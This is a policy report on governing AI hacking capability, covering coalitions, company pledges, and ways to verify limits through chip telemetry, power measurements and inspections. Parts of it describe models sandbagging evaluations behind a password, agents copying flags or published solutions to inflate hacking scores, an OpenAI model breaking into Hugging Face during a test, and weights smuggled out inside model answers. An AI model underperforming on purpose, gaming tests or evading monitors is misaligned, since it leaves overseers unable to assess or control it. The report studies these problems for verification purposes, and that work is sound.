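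Chan and Alden, of the London foreign policy think tank LSE IDEAS, warn that rival systems led by China and the G7, a group of rich democracies, could split technical standards. Each side could then classify hacking incidents and score AI models differently, so an alert from one would mean little to the other.

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot compel them, and his term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to do most of the persuading. The deadline is very short by UN standards. The General Assembly took five years to produce the cybercrime convention after deciding to negotiate one, and the UN working group on state hacking met for four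 years without adding a norm.

Countries therefore seem unlikely to agree on a framework with real oversight within a year. A short list of serious incidents that every country would report is more realistic, and the UN is the obvious place to include countries that neither the Paris group nor the testing network has invited.

### What a coalition can do without Washington or Beijing

The United States and China have often signed different documents.

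| Agreement | Binding in law | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | Yes | Member | Not a member |
| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | After ratification | Did not sign in Hanoi | Signed |
| Council of Europe AI treaty, 2024 | After ratification | Signed | Did not sign |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | No | Member | Not a member |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Refused | Signed |
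| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Attended but did not sign | Did not sign |

The Council of Europe treaty in the table concerns AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It shows that governments can agree on binding rules for AI, but it does not oblige them to apply those rules to national security work, so it does not restrict state hacking. The statement of February 2025 promised "open" and "inclusive" AI. Like the US, Britain refused to sign it, citing national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

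The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that frontier models could cause serious harm, including in cybersecurity. The declaration was easy to accept because it placed no limits on what its signatories could do.

A coalition can still do useful work without them. It can test any open-weight model without permission from the developer or its government, as AISI and its American counterpart did with the Chinese model Kimi K3. It can warn hospitals and power companies in its member countries about what such models can do. Its members can also regulate companies that want to sell in their markets. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to report serious incidents, wherever they are based.

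But the coalition cannot see what American or Chinese intelligence services do with AI models or make a Chinese company delay a release. It also has limited influence over American companies when the US government disagrees. For example, Anthropic could sign a commitment in Paris and then have to cut off foreign users because of an order like the one in June.

### Companies as parties

Companies cannot join a treaty, but they can make public promises alongside governments, which is valuable for handling AI incidents. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the source and the victim of July's most serious known intrusion, both signed the Paris Call. A government might need days to establish what had happened between them, while the companies could compare records directly. Anthropic also signed, and it and OpenAI built the models that broke AISI's records. The Paris Call therefore includes the most important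 known developers of AI hacking ability, even though their government did not join.

Company promises can easily be vague, however. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese firm now called Z.ai, promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. Each company chose its own level, and several missed the deadline. The Paris Call sets no deadline.

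Companies can also choose between several sets of principles, so they have little reason to accept a demanding one. Google did not sign in Paris, but within a month it joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted these ten principles after a meeting that King Charles hosted.

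Companies are therefore useful parties to agreements on sending alerts and giving testers access, because they hold the information and can act within hours. They are poor judges of whether their own model is too dangerous to release, because a cautious company loses sales to a less cautious one. A government can reduce that problem by turning companies' promises into licence conditions or laws that also bind competitors who never signed.

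### Starting small

The Budapest Convention is the best argument for beginning with a small group of willing countries. It took effect in 2004 after only five countries had ratified it, and it has since grown to about 80 members. Other countries copied its definitions without joining, and the negotiators of the UN convention copied them too. A small group that wrote a clear definition of a serious AI incident might have a similar influence.

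A small agreement can also give governments a text to use in a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks that governments could adopt quickly after an AI disaster. It also favours modular agreements and limits that governments settle in advance. The nuclear accident convention that followed Chernobyl supports the case for preparing early. Governments negotiated it quickly partly because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had written voluntary reporting guidelines the year before the accident.

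The Budapest Convention also provides an argument against starting small. After more than twenty years, China and Russia still haven't joined, and Russia's opposition to the treaty helped produce a competing treaty. Membership grew mostly among countries that already wanted to cooperate. Missing members matter even more for AI, because a cybercrime treaty with 80 members still helps police in all 80, while a limit on open-weight models fails if one capable developer outside it publishes its model.

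A small group should therefore begin with the parts that work even when others stay out, such as shared tests and alerts, and postpone limits on releases until the main developers' governments will accept them. When Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, it could bring this work to the group, which includes both the United States and China. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that AI will be at the top of the agenda and that he wants to advance international standards. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs both countries on board. Britain would first have to persuade Washington, which kept AI governance off the G20's agenda in 2026.

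## Verifying limits on a model's hacking ability

A limit on the hacking ability of AI models would be of little use to a government that couldn't tell whether its rival was complying. Researchers have proposed many ways to check what AI developers are doing, and in 2026 several teams tried some of them on real chips. Most of this work concerns caps on the size of training runs, so it only partly addresses how to verify a limit on hacking ability.

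An inspector could observe different things at each stage of a model's life. Chips and data centres are physical, expensive and hard to move. A training run uses a lot of electricity and sends large amounts of data between chips, from which an inspector could tell how much computing took place and sometimes what kind, but not what the model learned. Training produces a set of files, the model's weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that these can reach terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect, but the operator can easily make a spare copy. Tests measure hacking skill most directly, provided the model does its best and is the same one the company later uses. Once the model is in use, an inspector could detect an attack in progress by reading the model's instructions and answers, but this would also expose the secrets of customers and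 governments.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that an inspector has to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is and that the operator does no undeclared work. They conclude that states could eventually use six largely independent kinds of check, three that depend on technology and three that depend on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. But the study covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

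### Declarations, inspections and satellites

The simplest scheme needs no new technology. Each government lists its AI data centres and the chips in each. Foreign inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that the scheme could start immediately if governments allowed access. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let each member request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory to resolve a suspected violation. It would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but the programmes' value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

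A government could leave a data centre off its list, so inspectors would also need to track the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. Three companies make the memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory.

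Chips sold before an agreement are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch could match only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

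Satellites can help to find hidden data centres, mainly by spotting the cooling equipment that distinguishes them from warehouses. This works reliably for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It may not work for smaller sites, which look more like ordinary buildings, use less electricity and employ fewer people who might reveal their existence. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an inspection regime to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

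### Reports from the chips

Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings to the software that manages them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, which is built for data centres. Their 1,404 runs included training, the use of finished models, and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. A program that learned from the readings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

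The program wrongly flagged about 3% of the permitted work. At that rate, checking 10,000 chips doing only permitted work once a day would produce about 300 false alarms a day. Inspectors could make the program less sensitive, but it would then miss more training, or they could investigate only when it flagged many chips at once. Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 different ways. The program detected most disguises it had not seen before, but its accuracy on the hardest cases was only 43% to 87%.

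A more basic weakness is that the operator controls the software that collects the readings and could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that hardware prevents tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible design, in which a separate security processor would accompany each AI chip, inside a case that disables the device if somebody tampers with it. Rival blocs could each make their own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed, so neither side would have to trust the other's. An international body would watch the factories and test perhaps one finished device in a thousand.

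The system is only a proposal, and Aarne and Petrie accept that it would probably miss small amounts of unregistered computing power. They think this matters little for the most powerful models, but it matters a good deal for hacking.

### Recording traffic and repeating the work

Inspectors could also check a sample of a data centre's computations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. For each piece of data that enters or leaves, the device would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some fingerprints and the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers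 there would repeat the declared computations to check whether they gave the recorded results.

Inspectors would not have to repeat everything. If a share p of the operator's records is false and they check k records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the operator. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make the results of hidden work hard to send out of the data centre, as long as inspectors also guarded the building against other connections, but it would not stop the work itself.

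Verifying a calculation by repeating it works only if the repeat matches the original. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on this rounding. Cankaya (2026) tested whether that excuse is plausible in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Results on Nvidia chips were identical to the last bit when a few conditions stayed the same, such as the type of chip, the software version, the number format and how many requests the chip was handling at once. Only certain software routines, now rare, gave results that varied unpredictably.

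Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the exact results of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and confirmed that it works for a complete calculation by a small language model. An inspector would therefore not need the same chips as the operator.

Exact repetition would let inspectors enforcing a cyber agreement confirm that the model a company runs for its customers is the one it submitted for testing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a related check to detect someone smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in the model's ordinary answers. The paper tests the check on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has almost a hundred times as many as the largest of these.

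### Measuring the chips from outside

If the inspectors own the sensor, they don't have to trust the operator's readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing could escape a perfect electricity meter. Every calculation uses energy, so the meter sets an upper limit on the total. But the energy per calculation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Inspectors have to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, and the operator can use the slack:

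hidden work ≤ (highest cost − lowest cost) × declared work ÷ cost of hidden work

The following example counts only the energy used for calculations, while the full formula adds an allowance for cooling and idle chips. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work that could plausibly take between 1 and 1.5 joules each. A meter reading of 150 joules would not arouse suspicion. If the declared work actually takes 1 joule a unit, the remaining 50 joules could power 100 units of hidden work at half a joule each, provided the hidden work fits into the time that the declared work leaves free.

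Kimpson and colleagues found that on Nvidia A100 chips, the meter could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a number format that the chip handles faster. The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to evade the meter could hide at least 41%. The upper limit fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose further restrictions.

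A faster sensor can record the pattern of power use as well as the total. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Using five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 other workloads, their program distinguished between training, the use of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

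They then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. Even when the program had no examples of a given disguise, it detected at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for one characteristic step of training raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

But harmless work can produce the same pattern as training. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), five kinds of work that trained no model set off every detection rule in at least 97% of recordings. An alarm would therefore justify a closer look but not prove a violation.

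In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a monitor only on the operator's declared work, to flag anything else. On one H200 GPU, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the false alarm rate for a busy chip is uncertain. The test model also had only 168 million parameters.

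This method requires a recording that contains all of the declared work and nothing else. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recording altogether, the monitor raised almost constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. When the recording contained hidden training, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and sometimes run known training on the chip to check that the monitor still reacted, though these checks would not reveal every fault.

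None of these experiments monitored a whole data centre, where thousands of chips may work on one training run while others serve customers.

### Why a hacking limit is harder to check

A large training run at least gives inspectors time. From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand A100 chips, running at top speed in a common training format, would take just over a year to perform that many operations.

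An attack needs far less. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardened test network cost $168. If renting one chip costs $2 an hour, that money buys:

$168 ÷ $2 = 84 chip-hours

A cluster of 10,000 chips supplies this in:

84 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0084 hours, or about 30 seconds

The attack still takes about fifteen hours because each step depends on the last. Spread over that time, 84 chip-hours amounts to five or six chips running continuously. A large model may need more chips than that just to hold its weights. Kimi K3 would fill about ten H200s even in compressed form. The price of using a model is also only a rough guide to how many chips it uses. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the attack would need fewer than a hundred chips, while satellite detection becomes reliable at about 10,000.

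A margin of error that is acceptable for a cap on training is much too wide for a limit on hacking. The best energy limit that Kimpson and colleagues achieved, 5.9%, would leave the equivalent of 590 chips in a 10,000-chip cluster unaccounted for, which is enough for about a hundred such attacks at once.

Random sampling has the same problem. The cluster supplies 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and one attack uses about 1/86,000 of them. If the attack accounted for the same share of the records and the operator falsified only those, 3,200 random checks would have less than a 4% chance of finding any of them. An attack has to send traffic to its target, and a device on the data centre's cables would record it. But inspectors who received only fingerprints would not recognise the attack, and an operator could run the model somewhere the inspectors don't monitor.

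Even with complete access, inspectors could not be sure whether the work was for attack or defence, because defenders also look for flaws and write exploits. The records of both kinds of work can look the same until somebody enters a network without permission. Inspectors could ask who had authorised the work, but a military unit could truthfully say that it was testing its own country's power grid.

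The amount of compute used to train a model is also a poor guide to its hacking skill, because better tools and extra processing can improve that skill after training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore describes a rule on training compute as governing "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". Governments could learn from such a rule that a stronger model was coming, but they would have to test the model to find out how well it could hack.

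### Testing the model itself

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that shared approaches to testing for dangerous abilities could be among the most valuable results of US–China talks on AI. The two governments could compare methods without much risk. Using a test score as a limit would be harder, because developers would then benefit from a low score.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied whether evaluators can detect a model that underperforms on purpose. One team at AISI and its partner organisations prepared five models and trained some of them to do badly on certain tests unless they received a password. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to identify which ones, by reading the models' answers, varying the questions and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly and wrongly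 judged that all three normal models were underperforming on purpose. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on a single correct example of the task made every underperforming model show its full ability. The honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose. Revealing the full ability may be enough for an agreement, since inspectors mainly need to know how well a model can hack. But they would need to train a copy of the model, which takes far more access than asking it questions. Taylor and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, and long attacks on a network may be harder to judge.

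Leaked test content also distorts scores. Many hacking tests are puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found that AI agents solved 14.4% of puzzles from an established collection but only 6.3% of those in live competitions, whose answers were not yet public. Part of this gap could reflect a difference in difficulty. But when one agent was given a web search tool, its score on the old puzzles rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs showed 71 attempts to copy a flag or use somebody's written solution.

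Newer models show a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one test of exploit writing and 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to OpenAI figures cited in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was taking a hacking test at the time. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, most of the agents involved had already obtained the correct flags by a route that could be worked out from the test's published code. Their scores would have looked like hacking successes. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that the usual methods of detecting leaked content assess a whole set of results and can't show whether a model earned a particular success. To check that, inspectors would need a record of every step the model took.

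These leaks make models look more capable than they are. Under an agreement that capped hacking skill, the greater danger would be a developer learning the tasks and training its model to fail only those. The tasks would therefore have to be new and secret, although both governments would want to see them first to check that the test was fair. The most realistic tasks also involve zero-days, which neither government would want to reveal.

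A model's score also depends on the software around it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which success at the same hacking scenario ranged from 25% to 85% across five AI agents. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) shows that a strong model can build tools and procedures that improve a weaker model's results without changing its weights. The paper's tasks involved reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals, so the size of the effect on hacking is unknown. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its scores as a lower bound because better tools might raise the same models' scores.

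A low score is weak evidence of how the same model would perform with better tools. An agreement that limits scores would also have to name the test, because a model's score can vary widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard tasks on real products, averaged 59% on the company's test of complete attacks, and solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once. If the agreement set the limit only at "50% on a cyber test", the model could be permitted or banned depending on which test the inspectors ran.

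Closed models raise another problem, because no company will hand its weights to a foreign government. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that both governments inspect and trust. A developer could load its model there, the other government could load its secret test, and only the agreed result would come out. Some Nvidia chips already have a feature that runs approved code while keeping the data hidden from both sides. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-funded state. The data centre would also be an obvious target for spies. The two governments would still need to confirm that the company had not brought a weaker model to the test, and exactly repeating sampled answers could help them do so.

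### Which promises could be checked

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a common goal and, with some political limits, agreements to share knowledge of AI risks. They thought states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The evidence above suggests the following division for limits on hacking.

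| Promise | How a rival could check it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice before releasing a model | Compare the date of the notice with the release | Checkable now |
| Publish an accurate test score for an open-weight model | Download the model and repeat the test | Checkable now |
| Declare all large data centres | Satellites, chip sales records and inspections | Checkable now above about 10 megawatts, if inspectors get access |
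| Carry out no undeclared large training runs | Chip reports, outside sensors and repeated work | Needs development |
| Offer customers only the closed model that passed a test | A jointly trusted facility and repeated samples of the model's answers | Needs development |
| Keep a model's weights inside a secured site | Devices on the data cables and repeated work | Needs development |
| Keep no secret copy of a model | None | No known method |
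| Keep every model below a set level of hacking skill | Tests, but only of models that inspectors know about | No known method for secret models |
| Never prepare an AI attack on hospitals or power grids | None that separates preparation from defence | No known method |

Even the promises in the first group can be only partly verified. A government can see when a company releases a model without notice, but not when a military laboratory finishes one and keeps it secret. Repeating a test on an open-weight model can expose a false score, but only once anyone can download the model.

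The promises whose verification methods still need development mostly concern large, declared activities. Engineers could make real progress on those methods, but they can't decide how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley recalls that during talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

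Joint technical work can narrow such disagreements. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley suggests that AI specialists do the same in short rounds, starting before governments settle their negotiating positions. They could measure what each method detects, how quickly, and what secrets it reveals.

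For the last group, better sensors would not be enough. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds hardware for this kind of research, includes proof of secure erasure among the technologies that some schemes need. Such proof could confirm a deletion on one machine but would not rule out copies elsewhere. To check a promise not to prepare attacks, a rival would have to rely on leaks and defectors, as the West did with the Soviet germ programme, or trace an attack after it happened.

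## Rivalry, espionage and weak institutions as obstacles

Washington and Beijing could already check a few promises about AI models, such as giving notice before a release, but they have not made those promises, so verification is only part of the problem. American officials fear losing a technological lead, and many Chinese officials suspect that limits are meant to preserve it. Intelligence services on both sides also exploit the software flaws that an agreement would help to fix. Even if the two governments overcame these obstacles, they would need agencies able to carry out the agreement.

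### The argument from the American lead

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says China is willing to talk about AI because the United States is ahead, and that there would be no such talks if China led the race, according to Lawder's coverage of the May summit for Reuters. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, saying that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). President Trump agreed to the incident channel that month but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the lead, according to a November report on ChinaTechNews.

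On this view, the US lead gives China a reason to negotiate, but it is also the one thing the US will not trade away. The US would therefore accept only terms that barely slow American developers.

The claim about China's motives is hard to test. The US was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved little, so a lead alone doesn't make talks productive. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter post by a participant in unofficial US–China talks, suggests that Washington became more interested in talks because its lead was shrinking. An American government evaluation reportedly put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models. If only American companies had to test their models before release, Chinese companies would catch up faster. Criminals could also get capabilities from a Chinese developer that an American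 one had withheld.

China Books Review's *Before parity* argues from the history of nuclear weapons that credible talks on control must wait until China has comparable models. But the US and the Soviet Union reached modest agreements before their arsenals were equal. In 1963, they agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban, when the US still had several times as many warheads.

### The case against any limits

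*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the US should not negotiate limits at all. Its first argument is that the US and China want different world orders, both see AI as a source of power, and no treaty will change that. This is largely right, but it doesn't rule out every agreement. The US and the Soviet Union also wanted different world orders when they agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding.

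Dodge and Hochberg then argue that China would cheat. In their view, American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control. The Soviet germ weapons programme supports their argument, and the American charges of 2018 suggest that China's promise on commercial hacking did not last. But the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, with American inspectors watching. The risk of cheating is a good reason to prefer promises that each side can check, or that would do little harm if broken.

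China trails in the most advanced models and in the hardware that runs them, so Dodge and Hochberg expect it to gain from any rule that slows everyone else. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports the opposite complaint from Chinese critics, who see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the US lead.

Both complaints can be right, because they apply to different kinds of limit. Suppose China is eight months behind. If both countries stopped improving their models for a year and then resumed at their old pace, China would still be eight months behind. If they instead capped their models' hacking ability at the current American level, China could catch up in about eight months. A promise to report accidents would neither preserve the American lead nor remove it.

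Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign. This objection is serious for a limit on secret models, but much weaker for a promise to announce a release.

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the US should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the inputs, including chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that Western control of these supplies could last five to ten years. Their own evidence shows that denial is hard. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg want stricter enforcement, which might help. But a government can restrict exports and negotiate at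 the same time. Western countries limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, including while the US and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty.

### Criminals, accidents and one-sided promises

Being ahead of China does not protect an American hospital from a criminal who has downloaded a model, and it does not prevent accidents. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, and as long as American companies build the most capable models, they may well have the worst accidents.

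Some promises, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, are worth keeping even if the other side breaks them. If an American AI agent strays into a Chinese bank's network, telling Beijing lowers the risk of retaliation, even if Beijing has never sent such an alert itself. But a country that kept to a ceiling on its models' hacking ability could fall behind one that did not. Delaying a model's release gives the country's defenders time to install fixes, but its companies may lose customers to foreign rivals that don't wait.

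Critics can fairly point out that governments would mostly protect model weights out of self-interest, even without an agreement. Self-interest is less likely to be enough for alerts, which are useful only if somebody on the other side has agreed to receive them and knows what they mean.

Talks can also show Washington where Chinese AI is going, according to Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Without them, Chu said, the US would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is an effective answer to Americans who oppose talks, but in Beijing it would confirm the suspicion that safety talks are a way to gather intelligence.

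### Why Beijing wants talks and distrusts them

Chinese scholars give several reasons for wanting a deal. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thinks misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups is the best subject for early cooperation. Xiao, who helps run a security research centre at Tsinghua University, also fears that a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack and retaliate. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, add that failures and attacks will become harder to tell apart as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque.

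Xiao notes that Chinese President Xi made safety one of the four main themes of a speech on AI in July. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet (cited in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The article did not call for slower development, however, and others may read it as the journal's own view.

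Beijing also wants things that have little to do with safety. Before the May summit, Su (2026), a scholar in Shanghai, summed up China's agenda as "Trade, Technology, and Taiwan" in *Symbolic Summit Carries Vital Political Meaning*. Su listed easier access to American high technology among China's aims.

Chinese distrust of American proposals has several sources. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal for limits "as being a trap", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Geopolitechs describes a common Chinese view that the US negotiates limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Some Chinese experts also ask why a country without a comprehensive federal AI law should lead the discussion of safety.

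Others worry that foreign inspectors who examined a model's weights and code could learn a company's secrets, so China would probably refuse inspections. A deal between only the United States and China would also be hard to reconcile with China's claim to speak for developing countries at the United Nations.

Many Chinese observers doubt that an American promise would last, because Congress or the next president could undo it. They also fear that a future administration could use China's concessions as evidence that China had failed to comply. The doubt that a promise would last has some basis. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of president, and in June the US imposed and then withdrew its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 within three weeks.

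Most of this evidence comes from scholars and former American officials. The Chinese government has said little about the terms it would accept, and Xiao acknowledges that as of early September Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the talks. American proposals therefore dominate the discussion, which may feed the suspicion that the talks are an American project.

### What the intelligence services would lose

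A spy agency that learns of a zero-day has to choose between getting it fixed and using it. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, its own country's networks stay exposed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) feels this conflict strongly because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American government systems. China has a similar problem, since its rules have required technology companies since 2021 to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, which could let the security services learn of the flaws before a fix exists.

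In 2026 the NSA faced an unusually large version of this problem because of AI models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies complied.

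On 8 December the NSA rejected reports that it had asked companies to pause the research, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, so another office may have made it, but neither account establishes whether one did.

The NSA and two other federal bodies first made the discoveries public on 2 December, when they announced that American companies had found problems in some cryptography now in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the three bodies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing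 unreleased models. Newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are not affected.

The companies said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

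For months, a few American companies and agencies knew of encryption weaknesses that might also affect Chinese networks, and Beijing could not know whether the NSA was exploiting them. The episode does not show that the NSA wanted to keep the weaknesses for spying, and the agency's public advice to adopt the newer encryption will gradually make them useless. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms, so foreign defenders know the remedy but not which systems need it most urgently.

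Suppose the US had promised to tell China about any AI discovery that threatened critical infrastructure. A detailed report could have helped Chinese intelligence attack networks that had not yet changed their encryption, or read messages it had intercepted and stored. The NSA would resist such a promise, and China's Ministry of State Security would probably resist one that required it to tell Washington. A general warning with a recommended fix reveals much less, and the American government has now shown it is willing to publish one.

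The services would also oppose giving up their existing access to foreign networks. An incident channel is easier for them to accept because it does not affect that access.

### What governments can promise on companies' behalf

American and Chinese companies own most of the leading models, but only governments can sign an international agreement. The US government has limited legal power over a company's decision to release a model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that an executive order of June 2026 encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the most advanced models before release, so that it can test them for hacking ability.

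An American negotiator can commit government agencies to certain behavior, such as passing on what companies tell them. A promise that every company will report its accidents or delay a dangerous model would probably require new legislation or a Senate-approved treaty. Export controls can cut off foreign users, as they did in June, but they are not designed to stop a company from serving Americans.

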